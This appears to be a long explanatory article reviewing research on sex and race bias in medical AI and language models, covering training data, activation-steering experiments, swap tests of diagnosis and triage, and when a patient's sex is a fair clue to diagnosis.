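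One abnormal result does not prove that a doctor missed a disease, because doctors may reasonably leave a borderline value undiagnosed and some values return to normal. Among participants with anemia who still had no diagnosis at a repeat visit a few years later, only 26% were still anemic. But borderline cases do not seem to explain the models' results. When Jeong and colleagues counted only more severe anemia, the model trained on records found 48% fewer cases than the other model.

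### Training on what happened to the patient

Developers can avoid some of this bias by training a model to predict something other than the doctor's opinion. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) did this in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, using 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital. Their model estimated the chance that testing would find a blocked heart artery, based on information the hospital had at the start of each visit. They counted a test as positive if the patient went on to have a stent or bypass.

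Many patients with a high predicted risk never had the test. Among the untested patients in the highest-risk group, 15.6% died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of a blockage within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk reaches 2%. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared emergency-room shifts with different testing rates. High-risk patients who happened to arrive during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die over the next year. Doctors gave too much weight to chest pain, which would harm any group whose heart attacks more often occur without it.

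Even this model's training data depended on doctors' judgment, because test results existed only for patients whom doctors had chosen to test. If the model's predictions were right, testing the untested high-risk patients would have found 2,738 more blockages, about ten times the number that doctors had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. The doctors had seen electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that the model had not been given, and adding them lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients. The researchers therefore relied on what later happened to the untested patients instead of assuming that the model was right.

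Later diagnoses can also be biased. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used troponin blood tests to confirm late-diagnosed blockages, and an older version of that test missed many women's heart injuries in the Scottish trial. A model trained on outcomes confirmed this way would learn to miss the patients the test missed, instead of those the doctor missed.

Another option is to train on what patients report. Black patients and poorer patients tend to have more knee pain than other patients whose knees look equally damaged to radiologists on X-rays. In 2021, researchers reported training a model to predict patients' pain from the X-ray, without using the radiologist's grade. Its predictions accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9% for the radiologists' grades. Much of the extra pain seems to have come from knee damage that the standard grading did not capture.

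But a training target can be poor even if it doesn't depend on the doctor's opinion. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), an earlier paper by Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues, examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them, so a Black patient was considerably sicker than a white patient with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

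The remedy carries over only in part to language models. Each of the earlier systems predicted one quantity that its developers had chosen, so they could choose a better one. A language model first trains on a vast body of text, with no single target to replace. In later training, developers can still reward the model when its answer matches the patient's confirmed diagnosis. They would need reliable final diagnoses for enough patients, including those the first doctor sent home.

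### General text

Language models learn mostly from general text, not from hospital notes. In *Llama 2* (2023), a paper describing one of Meta's models, the developers report that more of the English training documents used "he" than "she," and warn that the model might learn less about contexts that mention women. That count doesn't cover illness, but *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) measures how strongly common training datasets associate particular diseases with race and sex. It compares those associations with the answers of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and with how common the diseases are in the United States.

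A model can pick up prejudice without reading any hospital notes. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) gave SciBERT, an early model trained on scientific papers, a line about a patient who became "belligerent and violent" and had it fill in where the patient was sent. It filled in the hospital when the patient was white and prison when the patient was Black. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, so it does not show how often the model gave such answers.

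### Hospital notes

Few studies have compared the same language model before and after training on clinical notes. Zhang and colleagues did this with SciBERT, which they trained further on about 2 million notes about intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. They then tested how likely each version was to fill a blank with a male or a female word in sentences about eight medical topics, such as heart disease and addiction.

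Before the extra training, scores for men and women differed significantly on two of the eight topics, both leaning female. Afterward they differed on seven, all leaning male. High blood pressure is about equally common in men and women, but men made up 56% of the patients with it in the notes, and the model came to associate it with men. The model did more than copy the proportions for each condition, though, because it also shifted toward men on mental illness, where women made up 52% of the patients.

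Pronoun use is only indirect evidence about diagnosis, but Zhang and colleagues also used the retrained model for 57 prediction tasks, such as identifying patients with heart failure. Miss rates differed significantly between women and men in 13 of the tasks, and men had the lower rate in eight of those. This is a weak pattern, and the study scored the model against billing codes, which include only recorded diagnoses. The before-and-after comparison covered only pronouns, so it can't show whether training on the notes widened the gap in miss rates.

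*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested whether ClinicalBERT, a similar model trained on the same hospital's records, reproduced the word patterns in its notes. It found 32 significant differences in the words the model predicted for different groups of patients, and 21 of them were contrary to the frequencies in the notes. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in the notes of Black patients as in those of white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man.

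Soetan concludes that the model produced most of these biases itself. The word counts may instead have had little influence on its predictions. If the two were unrelated, about 16 of the 32 differences would run against the notes by chance, and 21 did, which is not far above that. ClinicalBERT also began as a general model, so some associations may come from its earlier training. Either way, a developer could not have predicted this model's biases by counting words in its notes.

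Clinical training can also make a model less likely to change its judgment because of irrelevant details. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on cases from a children's emergency department. They added one detail at a time that should not affect urgency, such as the family's insurance or housing. The original model changed its triage level 16% of the time. After training on about 117,000 cases with the levels that nurses had assigned, it did so 5% of the time.

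The comparison did not vary the patient's sex. A model that gives the same answer when a line about insurance is added may still have learned the nurses' mistakes. Medical training did not reliably make the other models steadier, as some medical models changed their answers more often than general ones did.

Balancing training cases by sex does not guarantee balanced results. In *Women do not have heart attacks!*, Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on 2,048 French clinical cases divided almost evenly between male and female patients. When asked for new cases without a specified sex, including cases of heart attack, the models wrote about 1.9 times as many male patients as female ones.

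### Human ratings

After a model has learned from text, developers train it on examples of good answers, as *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) explains. People then rank answers to the same question, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Some developers first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings.

People who rank two answers about chest pain usually don't know what was wrong with the patient, so they choose the answer that seems right. If they find anxiety a natural explanation for a woman's chest pain, their rankings could reinforce the same pattern in the charts. Raters who are alert to dismissal could weaken the pattern, but only when they notice it, and a single answer that suggests anxiety may look reasonable. The bias appears only when someone compares many answers about women with many about men.

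There is little direct evidence on which of these happens in medicine. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* found that harms to gender minorities persisted in models after this kind of training, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models keep biases from their pretraining text, but neither paper is about missed diagnoses.

Later training aimed at bias has had mixed results. In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), extra training narrowed the gap in GPT-4o mini's accuracy between multiple-choice medical questions about male and female patients. But accuracy rose for some ethnic groups and fell for others, including Black patients.

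### Stereotypes in the cases that models write

Asking a model to invent patients is one way to see what it has absorbed. In research published in 2024, Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 for patients with rheumatoid arthritis, a joint disease. It described a woman 97% of the time, according to Ahsan and colleagues. About 66% of real patients are women.

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Newer models have since replaced both. Each model wrote 1,000 cases for each of 18 conditions, 36,000 in all, and the researchers compared the patients' race and sex with published US figures. They counted a condition as misrepresented if the share of any racial group or either sex differed from those figures by more than 20 percentage points.

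| Model | Conditions misrepresented by race | Conditions misrepresented by sex | Median excess of Black patients, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (earlier research) | 67% | 67% | 15 |
| o3-mini | 78% | 56% | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 67% | 31 |

The models consistently exaggerated whichever sex was more common among real patients. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the model chose patients by noting that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without accounting for how much more prevalent it was. Docking and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning may strengthen stereotypes by making them explicit. The size and kind of distortion also vary by model. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models, Baichuan left ethnic minorities out of its teaching cases more often than Qwen or Ernie did.

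These results are weaker evidence about diagnosis than they might appear. A model that has learned that 66% of people with rheumatoid arthritis are women will still write about a woman every time if it always describes the most typical patient. Diagnosis is a different task, because the model is given the patient's sex and has to work out the disease. A model that relied on the exaggerated figure there would miss the disease in many men. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, the real figure makes a woman about twice as likely as a man to have rheumatoid arthritis, while the exaggerated figure makes her about 32 times as likely.

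Matching the published figures is not an ideal goal either, Ducel and colleagues argue, because real-world statistics reflect human biases too.

### Where a model represents the patient's sex

Ahsan and colleagues studied where OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, represents a patient's sex. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the words into a new set of numbers called activations. They gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied the activations for the last word from a middle layer. They then asked the model to write a case of multiple sclerosis and inserted the copied activations at the name of the disease. Without this change, the model had described a woman 94% of the time.

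When the researchers at least doubled the inserted numbers, every new case described a man. In one example, the patient changed from Sarah Johnson, 42, to John Smith, 45, but the medical history stayed much the same. Race was harder to change because the model represented it across more of its layers.

The same method worked with numbers copied from a request about prostate cancer, even though that request never mentioned a man. Copying those numbers also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers. The model seems to use largely the same representation of sex for medical and everyday text, so an association learned outside medicine could affect a medical answer.

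To test whether this representation affects clinical judgments, the researchers took 1,000 hospital summaries of women that mentioned anxiety but not depression. They replaced words that revealed the patient's sex with neutral ones and inserted activations for "female" or "male" into the model. The model judged the patient to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often with the female activations. The rate was 8 points higher with activations for "Black" than with those for "white," although this gap varied widely with the wording of the question.

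This shows that the model uses sex when it estimates risk, but not that doing so is wrong. US doctors diagnose depression more often in women than in men. The model may have learned a real difference in how common depression is, or doctors' tendency to attribute women's illnesses to depression. None of the 1,000 summaries came with confirmation of whether the patient had depression, so the experiment can't tell which. It also tested only one small model, and others may represent sex differently.

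## Tests that change only the patient's sex or race

Ahsan and colleagues edited the numbers inside a model to find out whether a patient's sex affected its judgment. A swap test addresses the same question using only the model's answers, so researchers can run it on any chatbot, including commercial ones whose inner workings are secret.

### How a swap test works

Researchers write a case or take one from hospital records, then make a copy that differs only in the trait they want to test. For example, "a 58-year-old woman with chest pain" becomes "a 58-year-old man with chest pain" and every "she" becomes "he." They give the model each version in a separate conversation, ideally many times, and compare measurable results, such as how often it recommends the emergency room or how high it ranks the correct disease among possible diagnoses.

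If two versions of a case differ only in the patient's sex, a consistent difference between the answers must come from that. A surgeon who had just read about a man with chest pain would recognize the same case with a woman, so researchers usually have to show the two versions to different surgeons. The same chatbot can assess both because it starts each conversation afresh.

The test doesn't show which answer is right. If a model sends the man to the emergency room and tells the woman to see a doctor next week, it may have dismissed the woman or over-treated the man. Researchers need the confirmed diagnosis to know which happened, and few of the tests below had one.

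### Why the same prompt has to run more than once

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model recommends the emergency room in 60 of 100 answers about a man and 50 of 100 answers about an otherwise identical woman. The gap could be chance rather than dismissal, since another 100 answers about the same man might include only 53 such recommendations. The margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points with 100 answers per patient and about 43 points with 10.

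Researchers can measure how much a model's answers ordinarily vary by comparing two batches of answers about the same man. If those batches differ as much as answers about the man differ from answers about the woman, the test has found no effect of sex.

Tsintsiper and colleagues found that four models often gave men and women different lists of likely diagnoses. They ran every version of a case ten times and combined the results into one list of five. At the lowest of three randomness settings, the overlap between the male and female lists averaged 0.73 to 0.78, depending on the model. Two lists that share four of their five diagnoses score 0.67, so the lists typically differed by one diagnosis or none. The researchers had no second male list to show how much two lists for the same patient would differ by chance.

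Lowering a model's randomness setting makes its answers more consistent, but some variation remains. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, ran their test with the setting close to zero, then gave 192 of the cases to eight models again at zero. The diagnosis stayed the same 97.5% of the time. If swapping the patient's sex or race changed 2% or 3% of the diagnoses in their test, that would be about as many as change when the same question is asked again.

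Repeated runs can't make up for a shortage of cases. A test with 50 patients and 100 runs of each of two versions produces 10,000 answers, which give a precise estimate of how the model treats those 50 patients but a much less precise one of how it would treat others.

### Emergency cases with 32 patient profiles

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes one of the largest swap tests, published in *Nature Medicine*. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. These covered how urgent each case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether the patient needed a mental health evaluation.

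The models recommended more intervention for some marginalized groups and less testing for others. According to the summary of the results in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessment about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups. Mount Sinai reports that the models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income patients.

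The income result resembles dismissal, because poorer patients with the same symptoms got less investigation. The higher urgency for Black patients points away from dismissal. It could reflect over-treatment by the models, or it could offset a tendency to under-treat Black patients in real hospitals. It is impossible to tell which without knowing how ill each patient was.

A summary score can hide all of this. An earlier and smaller version of the research, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, used 500 invented cases. Each had 23 labeled versions and a control version that mentioned none of the traits. The researchers ranked the models by a bias score:

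- Bias score = the average, over all groups, of the size of the difference between the group's mean answer and the control's mean answer

The score is the same whether the difference is positive or negative. If one model rates every marginalized group as urgent 10 percentage points less often than the control, and another does so 10 points more often, both score 10%, although only the first is dismissing patients. Differences can also cancel out. If a model rates 50 cases as more urgent when the patient is Black and 50 others as less urgent, the mean for Black patients doesn't change and their score is zero.

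Chance also pushes the score up, because a difference can never count as less than zero. A model that ignored the labels but was undecided in 100 of the 500 cases, and in effect tossed a coin each time, would score about 1.1% on average. The nine models scored between 0.7% and 2.3% for urgency, so part of those scores may be noise. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much the answers varied between runs.

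For mental health assessment, the scores ranged from 2.2% to 25%, and chance can't explain the higher ones. The models rated Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients as urgent only 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than the control, but mental health recommendations rose by up to 32 points.

Part of the mental health effect seems to come from mentioning a trait at all. One case was a 45-year-old with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the patient was bisexual, gay or transgender, but not for the unlabeled control patient, and two physicians saw no reason for one. But the models also changed their recommendation when the patient was heterosexual. The same happened in three of the other four printed cases. An emergency note on back pain would not normally state the patient's sexual orientation,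 so a model may treat the detail as relevant because it is there. Comparing gay patients with heterosexual patients, rather than with an unlabeled control, would remove this effect.

It is also unclear whether recommending a mental health assessment amounts to dismissal. In another case, a 70-year-old had severe chest pain spreading to the back, which can be a sign of a tear in the aorta. Several models added a mental health assessment when this patient was described as Black or homeless. The models answered the questions about urgency, testing and mental health separately, so they may have recommended the assessment in addition to a scan. The extra assessment would be unnecessary and perhaps insulting, but it would not delay care the way blaming the pain on anxiety would.

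### Swapping sex in heart cases

For *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (2025), Krieger, Hameed and colleagues took the notes of 50 patients with heart and blood vessel diseases from a Boston hospital's records and made a male and a female version of each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, listed the ten most likely diagnoses for each version 100 times. The researchers then checked where the patient's discharge diagnosis ranked on each list.

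The patient's sex made a significant difference in 11 of the 50 cases. The model did worse for the woman in eight and for the man in three. The table gives the average rank of the correct diagnosis, where 1 is the top of the list.

| Discharge diagnosis | Female version | Male version |
|---|---|---|
| Bulge in the main abdominal artery | 9.11 | 6.23 |
| Atrial flutter (a fast heart rhythm) | 10.61 | 8.88 |
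| Narrowed neck arteries | 5.66 | 4.14 |
| Heart attack, complete blockage | 2.75 | 2.02 |
| Disease of the heart muscle | 10.87 | 10.35 |
| Heart attack, partial blockage | 10.91 | 10.47 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Coronary artery disease | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| Blood clot in the lung, first patient | 1.42 | 1.98 |
| Blood clot in the lung, second patient | 10.04 | 10.52 |
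| Blood clot in a deep vein | 1.02 | 1.43 |

Most of the differences are small, and for coronary artery disease the gap is only 0.03 of a place. All three cases where the model did better for the woman involved blood clots. If each difference were equally likely to favor either sex, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would happen about 23% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that the model favors men.

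GPT-4o seems to have often left the partial-blockage heart attack off its list for both the woman and the man, which is a larger problem than the gap between them. The lists had only ten places, so an average rank above 10 means that the researchers counted a missing diagnosis as lower than tenth. If they counted it as 11th, GPT-4o left out the heart attack in at least 91 of its 100 answers about the woman and at least 47 of its 100 about the man.

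In four of the 11 cases, the model ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman than for the man. Krieger and colleagues describe this as misdiagnosing women with anxiety instead of heart disease, but their figures for atrial fibrillation don't fit that description. The model ranked atrial fibrillation at or near the top for both sexes, and anxiety about sixth for the woman and eighth for the man. In the atrial flutter case, the model ranked anxiety above the correct diagnosis for both sexes. The team did not compare the rank of anxiety in the other 39 cases.

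The test's answer key is the discharge diagnosis, recorded at the end of a patient's stay. It is usually better than a first impression because medical test results have come in by then. But the researchers chose only patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with heart or blood vessel disease, so a woman whose clinicians recorded her heart attack as anxiety would not be among the 50. The test can therefore show whether GPT-4o misses diagnoses that clinicians made, but not whether it catches ones they missed. It also can't measure false alarms, because every patient had such a disease.

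The same researchers asked GPT-4o to invent patients with heart attacks, and 93% were men, compared with about 61% of real patients. When they gave the model real notes, changing the patient's sex made no significant difference in 39 of 50 cases. A model can have a strong stereotype of who gets a disease and still diagnose mostly from symptoms.

### Adding a psychiatric illness

Achtari, Salihu and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk*, tested whether a history of mental illness changes how a model judges chest pain. They gave GPT-4 pairs of patients, a man and a woman with the same type of pain, and asked which was more likely to have blocked heart arteries. Men's risk rises earlier in life, so the researchers made the women older, with an average age of about 66 compared with 53 for the men. This gave the two patients in each pair nearly the same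 risk according to European guidelines.

GPT-4 picked the woman in all five pairs and gave her age as the reason. When the researchers added one of five psychiatric conditions, such as generalized anxiety disorder or schizophrenia, to each scenario, GPT-4 picked the woman in only 11 of 25 cases. Achtari and colleagues suggest that the model may have discounted women's pain when a psychological explanation was available, as some doctors do.

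The psychiatric label may instead have made GPT-4's answers less consistent and, by accident, closer to the guidelines. The two patients had almost equal risks, so a model that judged them correctly would have had no reason to prefer either one. Choosing the woman every time was a mistake, perhaps from giving too much weight to age, and 11 out of 25 is close to an even split. The 25 cases were variations on the same five, and the researchers ran each one once. A better test would describe the same woman to the model many times, with and without the psychiatric history, and check whether the history lowered its estimate of her risk.

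### Eating disorders, where clinicians tend to miss men

A model that copied clinicians would not always disadvantage women. McCalla and colleagues chose anorexia nervosa because clinicians tend to under-diagnose it in men, ethnic minorities and poorer patients, who don't fit the stereotype of a thin, white, affluent girl. They wrote 1,152 short cases that varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence. Half described clear anorexia and half were ambiguous. They required ten models from five developers to give a single diagnosis for each case.

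In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed it in 29.8% of the men and 17.5% of the women, whereas clinicians usually diagnose it more often in women. Unlike the rest, two of the smaller models, from Meta and Mistral, also diagnosed it more often in women.

The ambiguous cases had no right answer, so the models' extra anorexia diagnoses in men were not necessarily a correction. In the one case the researchers printed in full, an adolescent boy lost his appetite after a stressful event, withdrew from other people and "denies preoccupation with food or weight." A fear of gaining weight is a central feature of anorexia, so a clinician could reasonably think of depression first. If depression is the better diagnosis in such cases, the extra diagnoses were false alarms.

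The effects of ethnicity were larger. The models diagnosed depression in 71% of Latino patients and 62% of Black patients, compared with 25% of white patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46% of Asian patients, 25% of white patients, 16% of Black patients and 7% of Latino patients. They also diagnosed it in 20% of low-income patients, compared with 27% of high-income patients. The lower anorexia rates for Black, Latino and low-income patients match the clinicians' stereotype.

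Averages for one trait can hide what happens to people with a particular combination of traits. The models generally diagnosed men more often, but they diagnosed anorexia in 99 of 720 answers about Latina women and only 7 of 720 about Latino men. They diagnosed depression in about half of the answers about white men and in none of the 720 about white women. Such complete agreement among ten models is surprising when the texts are meant to differ only in the patient's sex, so someone should check that the texts matched before relying on this result.

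Each answer had to be a single diagnosis, which may exaggerate the differences between groups. If a model rated depression slightly more likely than anorexia for one group and slightly less likely for another, it would give different diagnoses despite nearly identical ratings. Asking for a list of possible diagnoses would show how close the two were.

### Women rated as more urgent

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested triage using the records of about 190 real emergency patients. They gave each patient 12 profiles, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and asked seven models to rate the urgency from 1 (immediate) to 5 (not urgent).

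Three models rated women as more urgent than men with identical records. Claude 3 Sonnet's average rating was 2.68 for women and 2.95 for men, where lower means more urgent. That gap is equivalent to moving about one woman in four up a level. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had smaller gaps, of 0.16 and 0.11. The other four models, including GPT-4o, showed no significant difference between the sexes.

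Combining sex and race produced larger gaps. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and white men 3.05, a difference of two thirds of a level. Lee and colleagues write that white men came last in every model and that every model was biased in some way. But in their averages, white men came last in three of the seven models, once in a tie, and OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect of sex, race or the two together.

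The researchers found these preferences puzzling because they run against the usual disparities in health care. The researchers suggest that developers may have overcorrected in trying to make models safe and fair. McCalla and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results on women. Neither team tested its explanation, which would require comparing the same model before and after training for safety and fairness.

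Asking the models to reason step by step eliminated the gap between the sexes in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, and roughly halved it in Claude 3 Haiku. Docking and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that written reasoning may strengthen stereotypes when models invent patients, but the tasks differ. A model inventing a patient has only the disease to go on, while a triage model has the patient's pulse, blood pressure and complaint, and working through them may reduce the influence of the patient's sex.

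The swap test's ratings were not compared with what happened to the patients. Claude 3 Sonnet may have rated women too urgently, men not urgently enough, or both. In a crowded emergency room, moving one group up the queue makes everyone else wait longer, so favoring women can harm other patients even if it corrects for past bias against women.

### Chinese models

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan on 19 teaching cases, using an expert list of diagnoses as the answer key. The researchers combined sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance into 32 profiles and ran each profile 25 times.

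Changing the patient's sex moved the experts' first choice up or down the models' lists in 8 of the 19 cases, but it did not consistently help either sex. In one emergency case, the experts diagnosed acid reflux but also wanted doctors to consider a blood clot in the lung. The models ranked reflux higher for women than for men (average place 3.2 versus 4.0) and the clot lower (6.4 versus 5.7). This made them more accurate about the most likely diagnosis for women, but it would also have made them slower to identify a clot in the rare woman who had one.

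In two of eight cases, the models agreed more strongly with giving pain treatment to men than to women, by 0.13 and 0.17 points on a five-point scale. They also recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. The researchers thought this might be a way of turning away patients who are less likely to be able to pay.

The largest effect involved education. In a case of panic attack, Qwen included the correct diagnosis among its top three in 98% of answers about patients who had only been to primary school, compared with 31% of answers about university graduates. Diagnosing panic more readily in less educated patients is accurate when they are having a panic attack but dismissive when they are having a heart attack, so the same model needs testing on both kinds of patient.

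The researchers found no significant differences between groups in how often the models recommended advanced scans, which contrasts with Omar's finding on income. Changes to the patient's background significantly affected Ernie's ranking of the experts' first choice in 5 cases, compared with 11 each for Qwen and Baichuan.

### The overall pattern and the null results

Omar also led a systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), of 24 papers published up to July 2024. Of these, 22 reported bias. Gender bias was reported in 15 of the 16 papers that looked for it, and racial or ethnic bias in 10 of 11.

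Those proportions probably overstate how often medical models are biased. The reviewers warn that researchers who find no bias are less likely to publish. Several of the papers also have little to do with diagnosis, and instead cover recommendation letters, advice to students, the adjectives that Spanish models use for women, and a legal language model.

The review's table contains more null results than its headline suggests. Three of the papers on race found no significant bias in their main tests: one of GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy across racial and ethnic groups, one of racial differences in its diagnoses, and one of the tone of health-related text from GPT-3.5. Another paper found no gender bias when GPT-4 and Google's Bard identified emotions. Zack and colleagues showed that GPT-4 exaggerated differences between groups in who gets certain diseases, but according to Krieger and colleagues,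 they found no consistent difference in its diagnostic accuracy between men and women. The ChatGPT Health test also had a null result, though with wide margins of error.

In these tests of models from 2023 to 2025, changing the patient's sex or race often changed the answer, particularly when the case was ambiguous or the question was about mental health. The direction of the effect for sex depended on the model and the disease, and the evidence doesn't show that models generally take women less seriously. Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models, and McCalla and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the GPT-5 family even though it was available when they collected their data.

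### What a changed label leaves out

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom don't usually state their race, and many don't state their sex, but their dialect, spelling and word choice may reveal both. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research that found models biased against speakers of African American English in ways that are harder to detect than open prejudice. Changing "white" to "Black" in a neatly written case would not reveal this kind of bias. Developers also train models to avoid obvious prejudice, so a model may show less bias when a patient's race or sex is stated than when the style of the message suggests it. McCalla and colleagues cite psychiatric tests in which models' diagnoses stayed fairly stable, but their treatment plans got worse when the patient's race was stated or implied.

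A model can also give unequal advice without reacting to sex or race, as when it overlooks heart attacks without chest pain. Patients' wording can have the same effect. If women write something like "it's probably nothing" more often than men, and the model is less likely to send people who write that to the hospital, it will miss a larger share of emergencies in women than in men. A test that changes only the patient's sex would not detect this, because the wording stays the same.

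McCalla and colleagues wrote each case in conversational, clinical and person-centered language, and used all three styles equally often for every group. This was the right way to isolate the effect of the label, but it also removed any link between who the patients were and how someone described them, which is present in the descriptions a chatbot receives in practice.

Real medical notes raise a similar problem. When Krieger and colleagues changed a male patient to a female one, the notes still recorded the questions and tests the doctor had chosen for the man. In the Scottish hospitals, men with heart injury were about twice as likely as women with heart injury to have an X-ray of their heart arteries. If the same was true in Boston, many real women's notes would have contained less evidence for a model to use. The swapped notes therefore leave out one way that clinicians' dismissal could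 reach the model. They would also leave out the way clinicians write about patients they doubt.

Models can still associate a case with one sex when the patient's sex is left out. Tsintsiper and colleagues removed mentions of sex from their 50 cases and asked four models to label each patient male or female. At a medium randomness setting, all four labeled every cardiology patient male and every psychiatry, rheumatology and hematology patient female. When allowed to decline, GPT-4o mini always did, and the other three did in 58% to 84% of answers.

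Tests can mislead when the control is a patient whose sex or race is not stated. If a model already assumes that a heart patient is a man, adding the word "man" will change little and adding "woman" may change a lot. The result would look like a reaction to women, even though the model had assumed the control patient was male. Comparing the male and female versions directly avoids this problem.

Swap tests also assume that the answer should stay the same when only the patient's sex or race changes. Tsintsiper and colleagues wrote their cases to make that true. Lee and colleagues made it a working assumption because the US triage guidelines they used set no separate rules for men and women, but they acknowledge that sex can sometimes justify a different decision. In Krieger and colleagues' test, the largest gap was for a bulge in the main abdominal artery, which is much more common in men.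 GPT-4o ranked it almost three places higher for the man, as a good doctor might have done.

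## When a patient's sex is a fair clue to the diagnosis

GPT-4o had some reason to rank a bulging abdominal artery higher for a man than for a woman with the same notes, since the condition is more common in men. But this kind of reasoning is hard to tell from dismissal, because a doctor who sends home a woman who is having a heart attack can also say that heart attacks are less common in women.

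### Why a good diagnostician uses the patient's sex

A doctor starts from the base rate, and each symptom then raises or lowers the odds:

- Odds after a symptom = odds before it × (share of people with the disease who have the symptom ÷ share of people without the disease who have it)

In an invented example, 4% of the men in a clinic and 1% of the women have a bulging artery, and a certain pain is ten times as common in people who have the bulge as in those who don't. The pain raises a man's chance of having the bulge from 4% to about 29%, and a woman's from 1% to about 9%. The pain is equally strong evidence for both, but the man is still about three times as likely to have the bulge. A doctor who gave them the same estimate would be wrong about at least one of them.

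Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, defends using every trait that helps to predict illness, because more accurate predictions lead to better decisions. Leading institutions in some medical fields have recommended leaving race out of risk estimates, and Manski concludes that doing so would harm patients of all races. The same reasoning applies to sex. If a doctor's risk figures are right, knowing a patient's sex cannot make decisions worse, because the doctor can always ignore it.

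Ignoring sex can also hurt women. Under the separate thresholds in the Scottish trial, a troponin level of 20 nanograms per liter was a sign of heart injury in a woman but not in a man. Without the patient's sex, a model could not apply the right threshold. The University of Edinburgh reports that the new test found a heart attack or heart injury in 22% of the women and 21% of the men. By the trial's counts, the old test found one in about 16% of the women and 20% of the men. Any part of that increase that came from the separate thresholds required knowing the patient's sex.

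### Why the likeliest diagnosis should not decide urgency

A triage tool has to decide how soon someone should examine the patient. Suppose that, of 100 women with a certain chest pain, 70 are having a panic attack and 4 are having a heart attack. A panic attack is the most likely diagnosis for each woman, but sending all 100 home would leave 4 heart attacks untreated.

The right advice depends on the chance of a dangerous cause and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Call that chance p, the cost of a needless visit C_fp, and the cost of a missed case C_miss. Referring a patient costs (1 − p) × C_fp on average, because the visit is needless unless the cause is dangerous. Keeping the patient at home costs p × C_miss on average. Referral is the better choice whenever staying home would cost more, which gives this rule:

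- Refer when p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_miss)

If missing a case is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, the cutoff is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The table applies this cutoff to groups of 1,000 patients with the same symptoms and counts each needless visit as one unit of harm. All of its figures are invented.

| Group | Chance of a dangerous cause | Cost of referring everyone | Cost of referring no one | Advice |
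|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 900 | 5,000 | Refer |
| Women | 4% | 960 | 2,000 | Refer |
| Women, if their risk were lower | 1% | 990 | 500 | Don't refer |

Here, a man with a 10% risk and a woman with a 4% risk should both go in for care. If her risk were 1%, under the rule he would go and she would stay at home. That would not be dismissal if the 1% is accurate, because the advice would reflect her actual risk.

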